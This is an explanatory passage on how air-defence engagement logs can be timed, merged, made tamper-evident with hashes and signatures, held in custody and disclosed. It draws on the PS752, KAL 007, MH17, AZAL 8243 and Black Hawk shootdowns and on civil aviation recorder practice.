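Counterfeit satellite signals can be worse than jamming because they may shift a clock without warning. Each log entry should therefore include the time source, the last clock correction and the likely error. The recorder also needs a separate timer that runs steadily from start-up and that nobody can reset. If the main clock jumps when the satellite signal returns, the timer still gives the interval between two entries to within its own small drift.

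Investigators can then correct the earlier times by spreading the jump over the period since the last good signal. If a clock gained 1.7 seconds in a day, they would move an entry from the middle of that day back by about 0.9 seconds. The result is approximate because the rate of a clock's crystal varies with temperature. The log should keep the original time beside the corrected one.

The published times for Flight PS752 show why. The table compares the times in the interim report, converted to Tehran time, with those in the Canadian timeline, which relies largely on Iran's final report.

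| Event | Interim report | Canadian timeline |
|---|---|---|
| Operator reports the target | 06:14:21 | 06:14:19 |
| First launch | 06:14:41 | 06:14:39 |
| Second launch | 06:15:11 | 06:15:09 |
| Last signal between second missile and unit | 06:15:24 | 06:15:22 |
| Aircraft hits the ground | 06:18:23 | 06:18:23 |

Between the two versions, the times of the missile unit's four events all changed by exactly two seconds, while the time of the crash stayed the same. This looks like a correction to the unit's clock. The detection time does not fit that explanation, because it is 06:13:56 in both versions, but the Canadian team may have taken it from the interim report.

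The shift is within the three-second tolerance that the Civil Aviation Organization of Iran gave for its times, and the interval between message and launch remained 20 seconds. Combining times from the two versions would still cause an error. The interim report puts the airliner's last transponder signal at 06:14:58, and the Canadian timeline puts the explosion at 06:14:56, so the aircraft would seem to have transmitted for two seconds after the explosion that apparently stopped its transmissions.

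### Ordering events without a common clock

Within one device, sequence numbers give the exact order of entries even if the clock is useless. Ordering entries from several devices is harder. In 1978 the computer scientist Leslie Lamport published a method that uses counters, now called *logical clocks*, instead of times. It has three rules:

1. A device adds one to its counter at every event.
2. It attaches the counter's value to every message it sends.
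3. A device that receives a message compares its own counter with the attached value, takes the larger and adds one.

Suppose a radar sends a command post a track with the counter value 2. The command post's counter is at 5, so it numbers the arrival 6. The commander then sends the launcher a hold-fire order, numbered 7. Meanwhile the launcher, whose counter is at 3, fires and numbers the launch 4. When the order arrives, the launcher takes the larger of 4 and 7, adds 1, and numbers the arrival 8.

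An event that influences another through these messages always has the lower number, so the order (7) must have come before its arrival (8). A lower number alone doesn't prove that an event happened first. No message connects the launch to the order, so the launch may have happened after the order even though its number is lower. The launcher's own sequence shows that it fired before the order arrived, so its crew did not ignore an order they had received. It remains unknown whether the commander tried to stop the launch before it happened.

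A later extension, the *vector clock*, keeps a separate count for each device. With the counts listed for the radar, command post and launcher in turn, the hold-fire order is stamped (2, 7, 0) and the launch (0, 0, 4). Each stamp is larger than the other in at least one position, so the software can report that the messages do not establish which event came first. This makes a vector clock more useful in a log than Lamport's single number, which could mislead a reader who sorts the entries by it.

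Logical clocks can't measure how long anything took, so their values would be the same whether the crew had two seconds to decide or two minutes. They also don't capture influence outside the network. If the commander shouts the order across a field, the software has no record that one person's decision affected another's unless somebody enters it. The same applies to physical events, such as an explosion that two crews see.

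If the command post's clock is right, messages can still give rough times for events at a device whose own clock is broken. Suppose the command post sent a launcher a message at 10:03:50, and the launcher received it, fired, and then sent a reply that reached the command post at 10:04:20. The launch happened between those two times.

### Merging three logs

Merging the logs should begin with untouched copies of the originals. Software can then pair each sent message with its arrival and use the pairs to compare clocks, since a message cannot arrive before it is sent.

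In the same invented engagement, the command post had earlier sent a test message at 10:00:00.0. The launcher recorded its arrival at 10:00:02.5 and replied at 10:00:03.0, and the command post received the reply at 10:00:01.5. The launcher's clock must therefore be between 1.5 and 2.5 seconds ahead of the command post's. If it were less than 1.5 seconds ahead, the reply would have arrived before it was sent, and if it were more than 2.5 seconds ahead, the test message would have arrived before it was sent. The best single estimate is 2 seconds, which assumes that both messages took equally long.

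The radar's clock agrees with the command post's. The merged log might then look like this:

| Subject | Radar | Command post | Launcher | Merged log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity at launch | Unknown | Hostile | Hostile | Labels differ. The launcher copied the command post's |
| Hold-fire order | No entry | Sent 10:04:12, no acknowledgement | Arrived 10:04:17 | Arrived one second after launch |
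| Time of launch | 10:04:14 | No entry | 10:04:16 | Between 10:04:13.5 and 10:04:14.5 |
| Missiles fired | One | No entry | Two | Unresolved |

The corrected times show that the commander sent the order 1.5 to 2.5 seconds before the launch, which the logical clocks could not establish. The uncorrected times would have suggested a gap of four seconds. The link delivered the order too late, so investigators would now ask why the link was slow and whether the crew could have destroyed the missile once the order arrived.

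Some contradictions should stay in the log. A majority vote on identity would choose "hostile", although two of the three labels came from one judgement. Keeping only the launcher's count of missiles would hide the possibility that one had failed to leave its tube. Someone can check the tubes later only if the log still shows the disagreement. Every merged entry should therefore link to the original entries.

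A program that merges logs should also keep messages that have no matching arrival, without assuming they were delivered. For Flight PS752, deleting unmatched messages would have removed the operator's report, and assuming delivery would have created a false record that the Coordination Centre had been warned.

### Failed messages, old data and last orders

"Message sent" can describe several different events, so the log should record how far each message got.

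| Stage | What shows it | What could still have gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Written | A copy on the sender's console | The message never left |
| Transmitted | The radio's own record | Nobody received it |
| Delivered | An automatic acknowledgement | Nobody looked at it |
| Opened or heard | The receiving console, or a voice reply | The person misunderstood it |
| Answered | A reply with the message's number | The reply got lost |

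The entry for an unacknowledged message should also include the number of attempts, the state of the channel and what the sender did next. A busy channel suggests overload, while strong noise on a normally quiet frequency suggests jamming. An invented entry might read: "Target report 212 to battalion. Sent three times, 10:03:40 to 10:03:52. Channel busy. No acknowledgement before launch." With such an entry from Tehran, investigators could have told whether the operator had tried to call, and perhaps what had stopped him.

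Loss of contact also leaves old data on the screen. Software often keeps moving a track along its last known course, so the symbol looks live even when no sensor has detected the aircraft for some time. An aircraft flying at 250 metres per second can be 3 kilometres from its last measured position after 12 seconds. Each item's provenance already includes the time of measurement, so the log only has to add whether the display marked the item as old.

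Civil flight data can also be old or missing. According to Iran's final report, a civil-military coordination centre had radar data and flight details for Flight PS752. The Government of Canada could not establish whether anyone passed this information to the missile unit. A log entry recording the last civil air picture the unit received, or that it had received none, would answer that question.

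A unit that loses contact has to act on the last orders it received. The log should contain the exact wording of those orders, their version, time of receipt and expiry, and any instruction for a loss of communications. This record matters most where a commander has delegated the authority to fire. The Canadian team thought that Iran had probably delegated that authority to a lower level than usual, but was very unlikely to have delegated it to the operator himself.

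Headquarters should number its orders. If it sent orders 31 to 33 and the unit received only 31, comparing the two logs shows that the unit missed 32 and 33. The crew can't discover this alone, because silence might mean that headquarters has sent nothing. If the link has enough capacity, headquarters can reduce this uncertainty by sending a short "no change" message every ten seconds or so. The unit's log then shows when contact stopped, to within about ten seconds.

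### Loss or capture of the recorder

An enemy is likely to attack missile units first, as the Canadian team observed of the SA-15, and may destroy the log with the launcher. Crash-protected memory improves the chances that some of the log survives. A second copy, sent by cable to a vehicle a few hundred metres away, protects against a single hit but not the loss of the whole site. Neighbouring batteries can store summaries of each other's logs. If a battery sends a summary every 34 seconds and is destroyed, investigators could lose the last half-minute of its records, which is another reason to send firing decisions before other data.

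If an enemy captured the recorder, a complete log would reveal the radar's range, which flight profiles it classifies as missiles and when crews may fire. Encryption can prevent this. The recorder can encrypt each entry with a public key, while only headquarters holds the private key needed to decrypt it. The crew could not read the encrypted entries either, so they would need a separate short-term copy, which should be kept in memory that loses its contents without power. Headquarters must also keep spare copies of the private key in different places, because the log would be unreadable without it.

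Some military equipment has a control that erases secret data in an emergency. On a recorder, this control would also let a crew destroy evidence of a mistake. Encrypted storage removes most of the need for one. If designers include one, it should send headquarters a short notice with the time, the console and the number of the last entry before it erases anything. If the link is down, a separate device should store the notice and send it later. An investigator could then distinguish a recorder that the crew wiped from one that an enemy destroyed, although the notice would not show whether the crew had a good reason.

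## Protecting, keeping and disclosing the record

After a mistaken shootdown, the people who may be at fault often hold the best evidence. They could alter a log that survived the engagement, and even if they don't, outsiders have little reason to trust it. Cryptography can make later changes detectable, but a state can still refuse to hand over its records.

### A four-entry log with one change

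Headquarters can check a battery's recordings using digital fingerprints called *hashes*. The hash function SHA-256 turns data of any length into a 256-bit value, which engineers usually write as 64 characters. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same value.

Storing a hash beside each entry gives little protection, because whoever changes the entry can replace its hash too. In a *hash chain*, the software calculates each value from the new entry and the previous value together:

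h₁ = H(E₁), h₂ = H(h₁, E₂), h₃ = H(h₂, E₃), h₄ = H(h₃, E₄)

In the invented log below, someone changes "climbing" in the second entry to "descending" and recalculates the chain. The hashes are also invented, and shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Original content | Original value | Value after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:03:40. Aircraft detected, identity unknown | 7c1e | 7c1e |
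| 2 | 10:03:52. Altitude 3,900 metres, climbing | b04d | 19f6 |
| 3 | 10:04:05. Identified as hostile, source: voice report | e582 | 6a3b |
| 4 | 10:04:15. Launch, ordered by battery commander | 2f97 | d8c0 |

If headquarters received the value 2f97 just after the launch, it can tell that a log ending in d8c0 is not the original. If nobody outside the battery has the original value, the altered log looks genuine because its chain is consistent. Cutting entries off the end is even easier, because the first three entries form a valid chain by themselves. The battery therefore has to frequently send the latest value and the number of entries to someone outside it.

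To check entry 2 against the final value, a reviewer would also need to see entries 3 and 4. A *Merkle tree*, named after the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, avoids this by combining hashes in pairs:

left = H(H(E₁), H(E₂)), right = H(H(E₃), H(E₄)), root = H(left, right)

A state can now prove that entry 2 was in the log by releasing that entry, the hash of entry 1 and the value "right". The reviewer recalculates the root and compares it with the one received earlier, while the other three entries stay secret. In a log of about a million entries, the proof needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

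An outsider could work out a short entry, such as an identity field, by hashing each of its few possible values and seeing which one matches. To prevent this, the software adds a long random number, called a salt, to each entry before hashing it. The state releases the salt with the entry.

A *digital signature* links the log to a particular recorder. The recorder signs each entry or root with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. But an officer who obtains the private key can rewrite the log and sign it again. *Forward-secure* keys prevent this for entries signed before the officer obtained the key. After each entry, the recorder derives a new private key from the old one with a one-way calculation, then erases the old one. The same public key can still be used to check every signature.

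Suppose the officer takes over the recorder just after the launch. The recorder has erased the keys for entries 1 to 4 and holds only the key for entry 5. The officer can sign a false entry 5 but can't produce a valid signature for a changed entry 2. This protection works only if the recorder erases its old keys and nobody kept a copy of the first key.

### What these methods can't show

An entry with a valid signature can still be false. The missile unit that shot down Flight PS752 had a display turned by about 105 degrees, so a signed recording would have preserved the wrong bearings.

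The methods also don't reveal an event that nobody logged. Sequence numbers expose a missing entry only if the software had given the event a number. If a commander gives an order over a radio that isn't connected to the recorder, the order gets no number and the log shows no gap.

The key holder may also have been dishonest from the beginning. A ministry that controls the recorder's software could make it record false data and sign them with a valid signature. Cryptography can only help show that the record has not changed since a certain time. Independently inspecting the equipment and comparing the log with other units' records would reduce the risk of false data.

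### Publishing a hash after an incident

A state can fix that moment without revealing its data by making a *commitment*. No published rule appears to require this, but for a shootdown it could work as follows.

1. The unit copies its recordings and lists the files, including any it knows to be missing.
2. Software adds salts and calculates one root for all of them.
3. The government publishes the root, the time and a general description of the files, and gives a copy to an outside body.
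4. Months or years later, it releases some or all of the data with their salts, and anyone can recalculate the root.

In the four-entry log, the government could publish the root on the day of the shootdown and release entry 2 a year later. If the released entry read "descending", the calculation would not produce the published root.

The commitment cannot reveal changes made before it is published, so even a delay of a few hours matters. A government could also publish several roots for different versions of the log and later choose the most convenient. To prevent this, each recorder should have one numbered series of roots, and an inspector should be able to demand the data behind any of them. Ideally, every recorder would send a root to the outside body each hour, whether or not anything had happened. The government could not then delay the first commitment until it had decided on its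 story, and an enemy could not infer from the arrival of a root that a battery had fired.

Governments may dislike one consequence. If somebody leaks the log and its salts, the published root lets everyone confirm that the leak is genuine.

### Korean Air Lines Flight 007

Soviet ships recovered both flight recorders from the Korean airliner within about two months of the shootdown in September 1983. The government kept this secret, and ICAO completed its first report that year without the recordings. According to documents that Russia released in 1992, the government hid the recorders because the Soviet defence minister and the head of the KGB had warned that Western governments could use the recordings to show that the fighter had not tried to call the airliner on the emergency frequency.

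Russia gave the tapes to ICAO in January 1993, and French accident investigators read them in Paris. The Soviet Union and then Russia had held the tapes for more than nine years, so ICAO had to establish whether they were genuine. The investigators accepted them as authentic after comparing the cockpit recording with air traffic control recordings from Tokyo and checking the two flight recorders against each other.

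This is strong evidence because a forger would have had to match Japanese recordings that Moscow did not control. A missile battery's log could be checked in a similar way if another unit had recorded the same radio traffic or tracked the same aircraft. A hash published in 1983 would have made the check simpler, but the Soviet Union could not have published one without admitting that it had the recorders.

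The United States also had to correct what it disclosed. It played intercepted recordings of the Soviet pilot's radio at the UN five days after the shootdown. Within another week it issued a corrected transcript, in which the pilot reported firing his cannon before he launched the missiles. That supported part of the Soviet claim that he had fired warning shots, although the airliner's crew may not have seen them. This is a reason to preserve and disclose the original audio as well as a transcript.

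### Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17

A Russian-made Buk missile destroyed MH17 over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014 and killed all 298 people on board. According to the Joint Investigation Team, a group of police and prosecutors from five countries, the launcher came from a Russian army brigade and returned to Russia the next day, so any recording inside it would have left Ukraine with it.

Investigators therefore looked for radar data. Primary radar might show a missile because it detects echoes, whereas secondary radar relies on replies from an aircraft's transponder. Ukraine told the Dutch Safety Board that its nearby civil primary radars were under maintenance and that its military ones were not operating. Russia supplied a video of a radar screen but not the underlying data, which it said it had not kept because the crash was outside its territory. ICAO's standards call for keeping such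 data for at least 30 days, and longer if an investigation needs it.

In September 2016, two days before the Joint Investigation Team presented its first findings, the Russian defence ministry announced that it had found primary radar data after all. It argued that the lack of a missile in the data ruled out a launch from the area the investigators suspected. Experts consulted by the investigators thought the radar could have missed such a small, fast object. A hash made in July 2014 would have shown whether the data had changed since then, but not whether this radar could detect a Buk missile, because that depends on the radar's settings and filters.

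A Dutch court nevertheless convicted three men of murder in their absence in November 2022 and acquitted a fourth. The prosecutors relied on intercepted telephone calls, photographs and videos of the launcher, and forensic evidence. The court could not establish who had pressed the button or exactly why. It accepted that the crew may have meant to hit a military aircraft, but this was no defence to murder because the separatists had no legal right to take part in the fighting.

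The ICAO council also ruled against Russia in May 2025 without needing the name of the person who fired, as did the European Court of Human Rights that July. Russia has appealed the ICAO ruling. The court held Russia responsible whether the crew were Russian soldiers or separatists, and found no sign that anyone had properly verified the target. It also held that Russia's denials and failure to cooperate had added to the relatives' suffering, in breach of the ban on inhuman treatment. The crew have so far avoided prosecution because the launch record is missing, but Russia was still held responsible.

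### Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243

On 25 December 2024, Russian air-defence missiles damaged an Embraer 190 near Grozny during a Ukrainian drone attack. The crew flew the aircraft across the Caspian Sea but crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan. Of the 67 people on board, 38 died.

The recorders from the Azerbaijani aircraft that crashed near Aktau were kept in much better custody than those of Flight 007. Each of the two devices stored both cockpit sound and flight data, according to Azernews' *Azerbaijan releases preliminary report on Embraer 190 crash near Aktau*, and Azerbaijani representatives took part when Brazilian specialists retrieved the data. Orda.kz's *AZAL Plane Crash* reports that Kazakhstan's prosecutors held the decoded recordings and that Azerbaijan and Russia received copies. Any of the three governments could therefore expose a change that another made to the recordings.

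#### The recorded sequence

In a transcript from Kazakhstan's preliminary report, quoted by Interfax (2025), the crew reported a bird strike. In a passage published by The Times of Central Asia, a flight attendant told the captain that two seats had exploded. These recordings are good evidence of what people on board believed, but they do not establish the cause. According to Trend's *Ramzan Kadyrov reiterates condolences over Baku–Grozny aircraft crash*, the preliminary report contained no evidence of a collision with birds.

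Trend's summary describes two external sounds, 24 seconds apart, and the failure of all three hydraulic systems. It gives intervals of 4, 6 and 21 seconds for the failures but does not make clear when the second and third intervals begin. If all three start at the first sound, the last system failed 3 seconds before the second sound, so the first explosion alone had disabled the hydraulics. If each starts at the previous failure, the last system failed 31 seconds after the first sound, and the second explosion may have contributed. Publishing the time of each event would remove the ambiguity.

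According to the same summary, the main control systems failed at 05:13:32. More than eight minutes later, at 05:21:42, a liaison officer told Grozny that "Carpet", an emergency closure of the airspace, was in force, which was too late for this flight. The time of the warning does not show when the military ordered the closure, and neither can the aircraft's recorders. That information would be in Russian military records, which are not public.

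#### Russia's statements and the unfinished investigation

President Putin apologised three days after the crash for a "tragic incident" in Russian airspace, but did not acknowledge until October 2025 that Russia had hit the aircraft. Two missiles had exploded within metres of the airliner without hitting it directly, according to Kommersant's *Лавров*. In April 2026 Russia and Azerbaijan announced a settlement that included compensation. Their joint statement attributed the crash to an unintentional act by an air-defence system, according to Lada.kz's *Россия и Азербайджан поставили точку в деле о крушении самолета AZAL*.

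Tengrinews.kz's *AZAL plane crash near Aktau* summarises the investigators' latest report, an interim statement that Kazakhstan published on the first anniversary of the crash. The statement concludes that warhead fragments presumably caused the damage, but that the commission could not establish what the fragments belonged to. This is more cautious than the earlier account from Azerbaijani officials, who identified the weapon as a Russian Pantsir missile. Heat had also prevented specialists from retrieving data from the aircraft's central maintenance computer. The investigators had the recorders and the wreckage, but without the launcher's records they still could not formally identify the weapon.

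In March 2026, Kazakhstan's deputy prime minister said the commission had all the manufacturers' expert reports and had to complete its technical findings within a few months, according to Report's *Kazakhstan completes AZAL plane expert reviews, finalizing technical findings* (2026). Report's *Kazakhstan continues probe into AZAL crash near Aktau* (2026) confirms the work continued after the settlement. No final report appears to be public.

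The criminal inquiry in Russia is less likely to add anything. Azerbaijan's foreign minister said in December 2025 that Russia's chief investigator had written to say the case had ended, and that the letter had caused "serious surprise" in Baku (OC Media, *Kazakhstan’s interim report finds ‘warhead elements’ caused Azerbaijan Airlines crash*). In July 2025 an Azerbaijani website had published an anonymous letter with a statement attributed to the battery's commander, allegedly describing fog, poor communications and an order from the defence ministry to fire. Outsiders can't confirm the statement, but they could have checked it against a leaked log if the battery had regularly sent out hashes of that log.

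### Secrecy, self-incrimination and the families' claim

Governments have good reasons to hide parts of a log from an enemy, but rarely the whole log. An enemy learns little from knowing that the system was in automatic mode at 10:04, and a threshold may lose its military value once the software changes.

Courts differ in how they respond when a state withholds evidence. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), Britain refused to produce naval orders on grounds of secrecy, and the International Court of Justice declined to draw conclusions from the refusal. The European Court of Human Rights is more willing to draw inferences against a government that withholds information only it has. A commitment would strengthen the case for such an inference, because the state could no longer claim that the files never existed.

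Operators who expect prosecutors to use every word against them will say less, both during an engagement and afterwards. But the right not to incriminate oneself mainly protects people from being forced to give evidence against themselves. In *Saunders v. United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights objected to the use of a businessman's compelled answers at his trial, but distinguished them from material that exists independently of a suspect's will, such as documents seized under a warrant.

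Radar data, button presses and routine recordings probably count as documents. A statement that an officer has to make after the shot is closer to a compelled answer, so the system should store it separately and keep it from prosecutors unless the officer agrees or a court allows its use. A reason code pressed during an engagement is harder to classify, although making it optional weakens the argument that the officer was compelled to give it. Civil aviation has its own rules for balancing the protection and disclosure of recordings in accident investigations.

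Families want to know why their relatives died, and in Europe an effective investigation must involve them as far as their interests require. Informing families conflicts less with secrecy than governments sometimes suggest, because they need to know the sequence of decisions, which checks the crew skipped and which superiors knew of the danger more than they need to know a radar's exact range. It conflicts more with protecting operators, because some families want named people to stand trial. Compensation does not settle the families' claim to the truth. The Russian and Azerbaijani governments reached an agreement over Flight 8243, but it did not include the release of the battery's records.

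### Who should hold the record

| Custodian | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The unit | Has the data at once and knows how to read them | Is investigating itself |
| Inspector general | Has security clearance and works outside the unit's chain of command | Belongs to the same government |
| Court | Can order disclosure and hear both sides | Usually becomes involved late |
| International body | Is more credible to other states | Depends on governments to supply the data |

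A unit has to keep a copy of the log, since it may need the data to correct a fault before the next attack, but it should not have the only one. An inspector general could take the sealed original within hours, but inspectors general are not fully independent. American law lets the defence secretary block some of the Pentagon inspector general's investigations on national security grounds, with notice to Congress, and President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general in January 2025.

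A judge is harder to remove and can let lawyers with security clearance examine secret entries. But a court can't easily protect evidence before anyone has brought a case, and a domestic court may defer to the military. An international body is less likely to defer, but it depends on states to hand over their records. ICAO could authenticate the Flight 007 tapes only after Russia chose to release them, and few states would send a foreign organisation their complete air-defence data.

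The inspector general could hold the encrypted original and the international body only a hash of it, while the ministry, the inspector general and a judge each held part of the decryption key. Secret sharing would let any two of these three rebuild the key, but one part alone would reveal nothing. The judge and the inspector general could then open the file without the ministry's consent. The ministry could still open it with a compliant inspector general, so the system should record every opening and notify the judge.

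### How long to keep it and when to release it

Thirty days is too short a time to keep a military record. The tapes from Korean Air Lines Flight 007 became useful after nine years, and the European Court of Human Rights ruled on Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 almost eleven years after it was shot down. The Rome Statute sets no time limit for prosecuting war crimes.

One possible schedule would keep routine recordings for 90 days, decisions to hold fire for five years and every launch for at least 20. If anyone died, only an independent authority should be able to approve deletion. These periods are a synthesis, and a force could reasonably choose others. Video from ten consoles would fill about 49 terabytes in 90 days, which is manageable for a fixed site but awkward for a mobile battery. The archive must also keep the software that reads the data. In 2017, researchers produced a practical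 collision for SHA-1, once a standard hash function, so archivists should calculate a fresh hash with a newer function before the old one becomes unsafe.

Release can then take place in stages, again as a proposal:

| When | Who receives it | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | Affected governments and the public | Whether the state's own unit fired, the time, and a hash of the records |
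| Within weeks | Investigators and the state that lost the aircraft | Tracks, IFF exchanges and radio recordings, with secret settings removed |
| During a trial or inquiry | Judges and cleared lawyers | The full log |
| At the end of the inquiry | Families first, then the public | The sequence of decisions, with roles in place of names where necessary |
| At a fixed review date | The public | Entries that no longer need protection |

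Investigators used a form of graded disclosure for MH17. The United States gave them a statement about the launch site, and a Dutch prosecutor inspected the secret intelligence behind it but could not publish it. This is better than an unsupported assertion, though the defence and the families had to trust the prosecutor's reading of the intelligence.

A Merkle tree would reduce the trust needed. If the state had published the root and the number of entries on the day of the incident, each withheld entry would still appear in the released version as a hash. Readers could count the omissions and check that the visible entries had not been altered. The redacted Gettysburg report offers no such check. The count would not show whether the omissions were justified, so a judge or inspector with access to the full log should review each one and publish the reason for keeping it secret.

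## Practices taken from civil and military aviation

Civil aviation has spent more than half a century on problems that hashes and custody rules don't solve, such as what a recorder must capture and who may use the recordings after an accident. Some of its practices have been formally proposed for robots, cars or weapons, while others serve only as analogies.

### Flight recorders

An airliner's flight data recorder stores measurements such as altitude, speed and the position of the controls. American rules require recently built airliners to record at least 88 kinds of measurement, and specify the range, accuracy, sampling interval and resolution of each. Similar specifications would suit an engagement log. They could require radar altitude once a second with a stated error, and transponder altitude as a separate field. Nobody appears to have formally proposed such specifications for air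 defence.

A flight recorder's memory must survive an impact of 3,400 g and an hour in a fire at 1,100 °C, which are tests meant to represent aircraft crashes. Solid rocket propellant burns much hotter, so a recorder beside a launcher would need more protection, or a second copy of the log would have to be kept elsewhere.

The cockpit voice recorder also captures engine noise, alarms and the clicks of switches. Investigators can use these sounds to work out when things happened and how busy the crew were. The first recorders, in 1966, kept 30 minutes of sound, and the American minimum later rose to two hours. A rule from the US aviation regulator, the FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026), raises this minimum to 25 hours for new aircraft. International and European rules have required 25 hours on large new aircraft since 2021. A later FAA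 notice, *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*, gives 16 May 2030 as the deadline for many existing airliners to comply.

A near miss prompted the change. In July 2017 an Air Canada crew approaching San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway and descended to about 100 feet, over aircraft waiting to take off. By the time the airline's officials understood how serious this was, the cockpit voice recorder had overwritten the crew's conversation, so investigators could not use the recording to learn what the pilots had thought they were looking at.

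A 25-hour recording limit would cover a shorter period in a missile battery than in an airliner. An airliner's recorder runs only while the aircraft has power, so 25 hours of sound can cover several days, but a battery on alert runs continuously. The report of the San Francisco incident took 46 hours to reach investigators, and a battery's 25-hour recorder would have overwritten the event by then. A pre-event buffer of about a day is therefore long enough only if somebody notices the problem within a day.

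Cost is a reason to fit recorders early. The FAA estimated that a 25-hour recorder adds at most $5,209 to the equipment cost of a new aircraft. Replacing the recorders in about 23,000 existing aircraft would cost roughly $582 million, excluding installation. That is nearly four times the extra cost for all the aircraft due to be built over 20 years.

Pilots' unions objected that longer recordings would expose crews to discipline and make them speak less openly. The FAA may not use the recordings to fine pilots or act against their licences, but it acknowledged that it cannot control what an aircraft's owner does with them. That would be a serious gap in air defence, where the recorder's owner also employs the crew and can put them on trial.

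### Recorded radar and speech

Air traffic control centres record radar data, radio channels and telephone lines, so investigators can replay the traffic picture alongside the speech. ICAO also recommends recording background sound at controllers' workstations and keeping at least the last 24 hours. These recordings are a closer model for a command post than an aircraft's recorders, because controllers, like command post crews, watch tracks on screens and give orders by voice. Nobody appears to have formally proposed this analogy.

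The replay has to reproduce each person's display, which investigators could not do for some of the officers on USS Vincennes.

Civil recordings also provide independent evidence, because the unit that fired does not control them. After any launch near civil traffic, a military headquarters could automatically ask neighbouring control centres to keep their data beyond the usual 30 days. The request would need to go out even if the target appeared hostile, because it may later turn out to have been an airliner.

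### Annex 13 and just culture

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention contains ICAO's standards for investigating civil aircraft accidents. An investigation's sole objective is to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame or liability, which courts may do separately. The Annex restricts the use of witness statements and cockpit recordings for purposes other than accident investigation, but a designated authority can allow disclosure if the benefit outweighs the likely harm to future investigations.

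*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) proposed a similar approach for robots that work among people. Investigators would establish what happened, why it happened and what should change. The same questions would suit a mistaken engagement, but Annex 13 covers only part of such an event. It applies to civil aircraft, and when Iran's civil investigators used it to investigate Flight PS752, they left the military's actions outside their remit.

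The protection depends on what aviation specialists call a *just culture*. Employers do not punish people for honest mistakes that match their training and experience, but they do not excuse gross negligence or deliberate violations. A crew will trust this system only if the person who decides how to classify an operator's action is not defending the crew's chain of command.

### Routine analysis and confidential reports

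Airlines use software to search recordings of ordinary flights for events such as an approach flown too fast. An analyst looks for patterns, and many airlines let only a trusted intermediary identify and speak to the crew. ICAO requires operators of large airliners to have a flight data analysis programme.

An air-defence force could search its recordings for friendly aircraft that almost met the criteria for firing, or for alarms that no operator answered. The US Air Force already analyses flight data from its own aircraft, but there appears to be no public proposal to analyse missile crews' decisions in the same way. The practice would suit missile crews well, because much of the necessary data comes from watching ordinary traffic.

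Confidential reports supply information that sensors do not record. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach procedure and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. In 1976 the United States opened a national reporting system run by NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes names from the reports, and the FAA generally may not use them to punish the people who sent them, except in cases of accidents or crimes.

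A missile operator could use such a system to report confusion about a firing mode even if the shift ended without a launch. Keeping reports anonymous would be harder than in civil aviation because, if only six batteries use a certain radar, the date and a short description may identify the crew. The office that receives reports may have to combine several before sending anything to commanders. This use is an analogy with aviation, not an existing proposal.

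### The Black Hawk shootdown

The US military separates safety investigations from legal or accident investigations. Safety investigators promise witnesses confidentiality and share their findings only with people who can prevent another accident. Legal or accident investigators collect evidence that courts, claimants and commanders can use. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997) describes what happened to this separation after two American F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawks over northern Iraq on 14 April 1994.

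The two Black Hawk helicopters were carrying officials through a no-fly zone. The crew of the AWACS radar aircraft controlling the F-15 fighters knew the helicopters were in the area but did not tell the F-15 pilots. The pilots twice reported unknown contacts. Each then flew past the helicopters once, at a speed and distance that made him unlikely to see their markings. The lead pilot mistook them for Iraqi Hinds. His wingman could not confirm this but did not tell him so, and each pilot shot down one helicopter.

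The task force commander began a safety investigation that day and appointed the former commander of the operation's own air component to lead it. Later the same day, the defence secretary ordered the more public kind of investigation, and the safety investigation ended. Witnesses therefore spoke to a board whose evidence could be used to bring charges.

The wingman told the board that his radio call of "Tally 2" meant only that he saw two helicopters. After the military charged him with 26 counts of negligent homicide, he testified that he had positively identified them as Hinds, and the Air Force dropped the charges. The change in his account does not show which version was true. A confidential interview might have produced a fuller account before anyone faced charges, but outsiders can compare the two versions only because the first was not confidential.

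#### What the inquiry missed

GAO concluded that the accident board had met its objectives but found important gaps in its report. The board did not discuss the pilots' duty to report unknown aircraft to the Airborne Command Element, an officer on the AWACS aircraft who represented the air commander. It also quoted a senior officer's mistaken statement that the Airborne Command Element had no authority to stop the engagement, although the board had evidence of that authority.

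The board's president attributed the missing IFF reply to an incorrect code on the helicopters. A later Air Force analysis, based on the settings the pilots remembered, indicated that some of their interrogations should have produced a reply regardless of the code, but it could not explain why none did. This weakens any explanation based on the wrong code alone. A recording of the switch settings would have been better evidence than the pilots' memories.

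The board also did not know about a warning sign a week earlier, when F-15 pilots at first ignored an order from the Airborne Command Element to break off an interception of an Iraqi aircraft. The director of air operations then orally reminded fighter pilots to report to that officer. Officials later told GAO about wider discipline problems and intense rivalry between F-15 and F-16 pilots. A written near-miss report would have brought the earlier incident to the board's attention, but reporting alone would not have been enough. The director had heard about the incident and acted on it, yet the pilots who shot down the Black Hawks still did not make the required report.

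The military investigated 14 officers for possible offences and court-martialled one, an AWACS officer, who was acquitted. The Pentagon refused to let GAO interview the officials who had handled the disciplinary cases, arguing that this would threaten the independence of military justice. GAO found no evidence of improper influence but could not fully rule it out. The Pentagon maintained that the gaps in the board's report would not have changed the board president's conclusions.

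The safety and legal investigations should both have continued. They could have used the same recordings, with only the safety investigators hearing confidential statements. Witnesses had a reason to protect themselves when there was only a legal investigation, but a safety investigation alone would have left the families and Congress with much less to examine.

### The ethical black box

Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The case for an ethical black box*, proposed that every robot and autonomous system carry an equivalent of the flight data recorder. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) adds that the device should record the internal states of the robot's *ethical governor*, software that checks planned actions against rules. The roboticist Ronald Arkin originally designed such a governor for armed robots. A record of the governor's states would resemble the rule entries in an engagement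 log.

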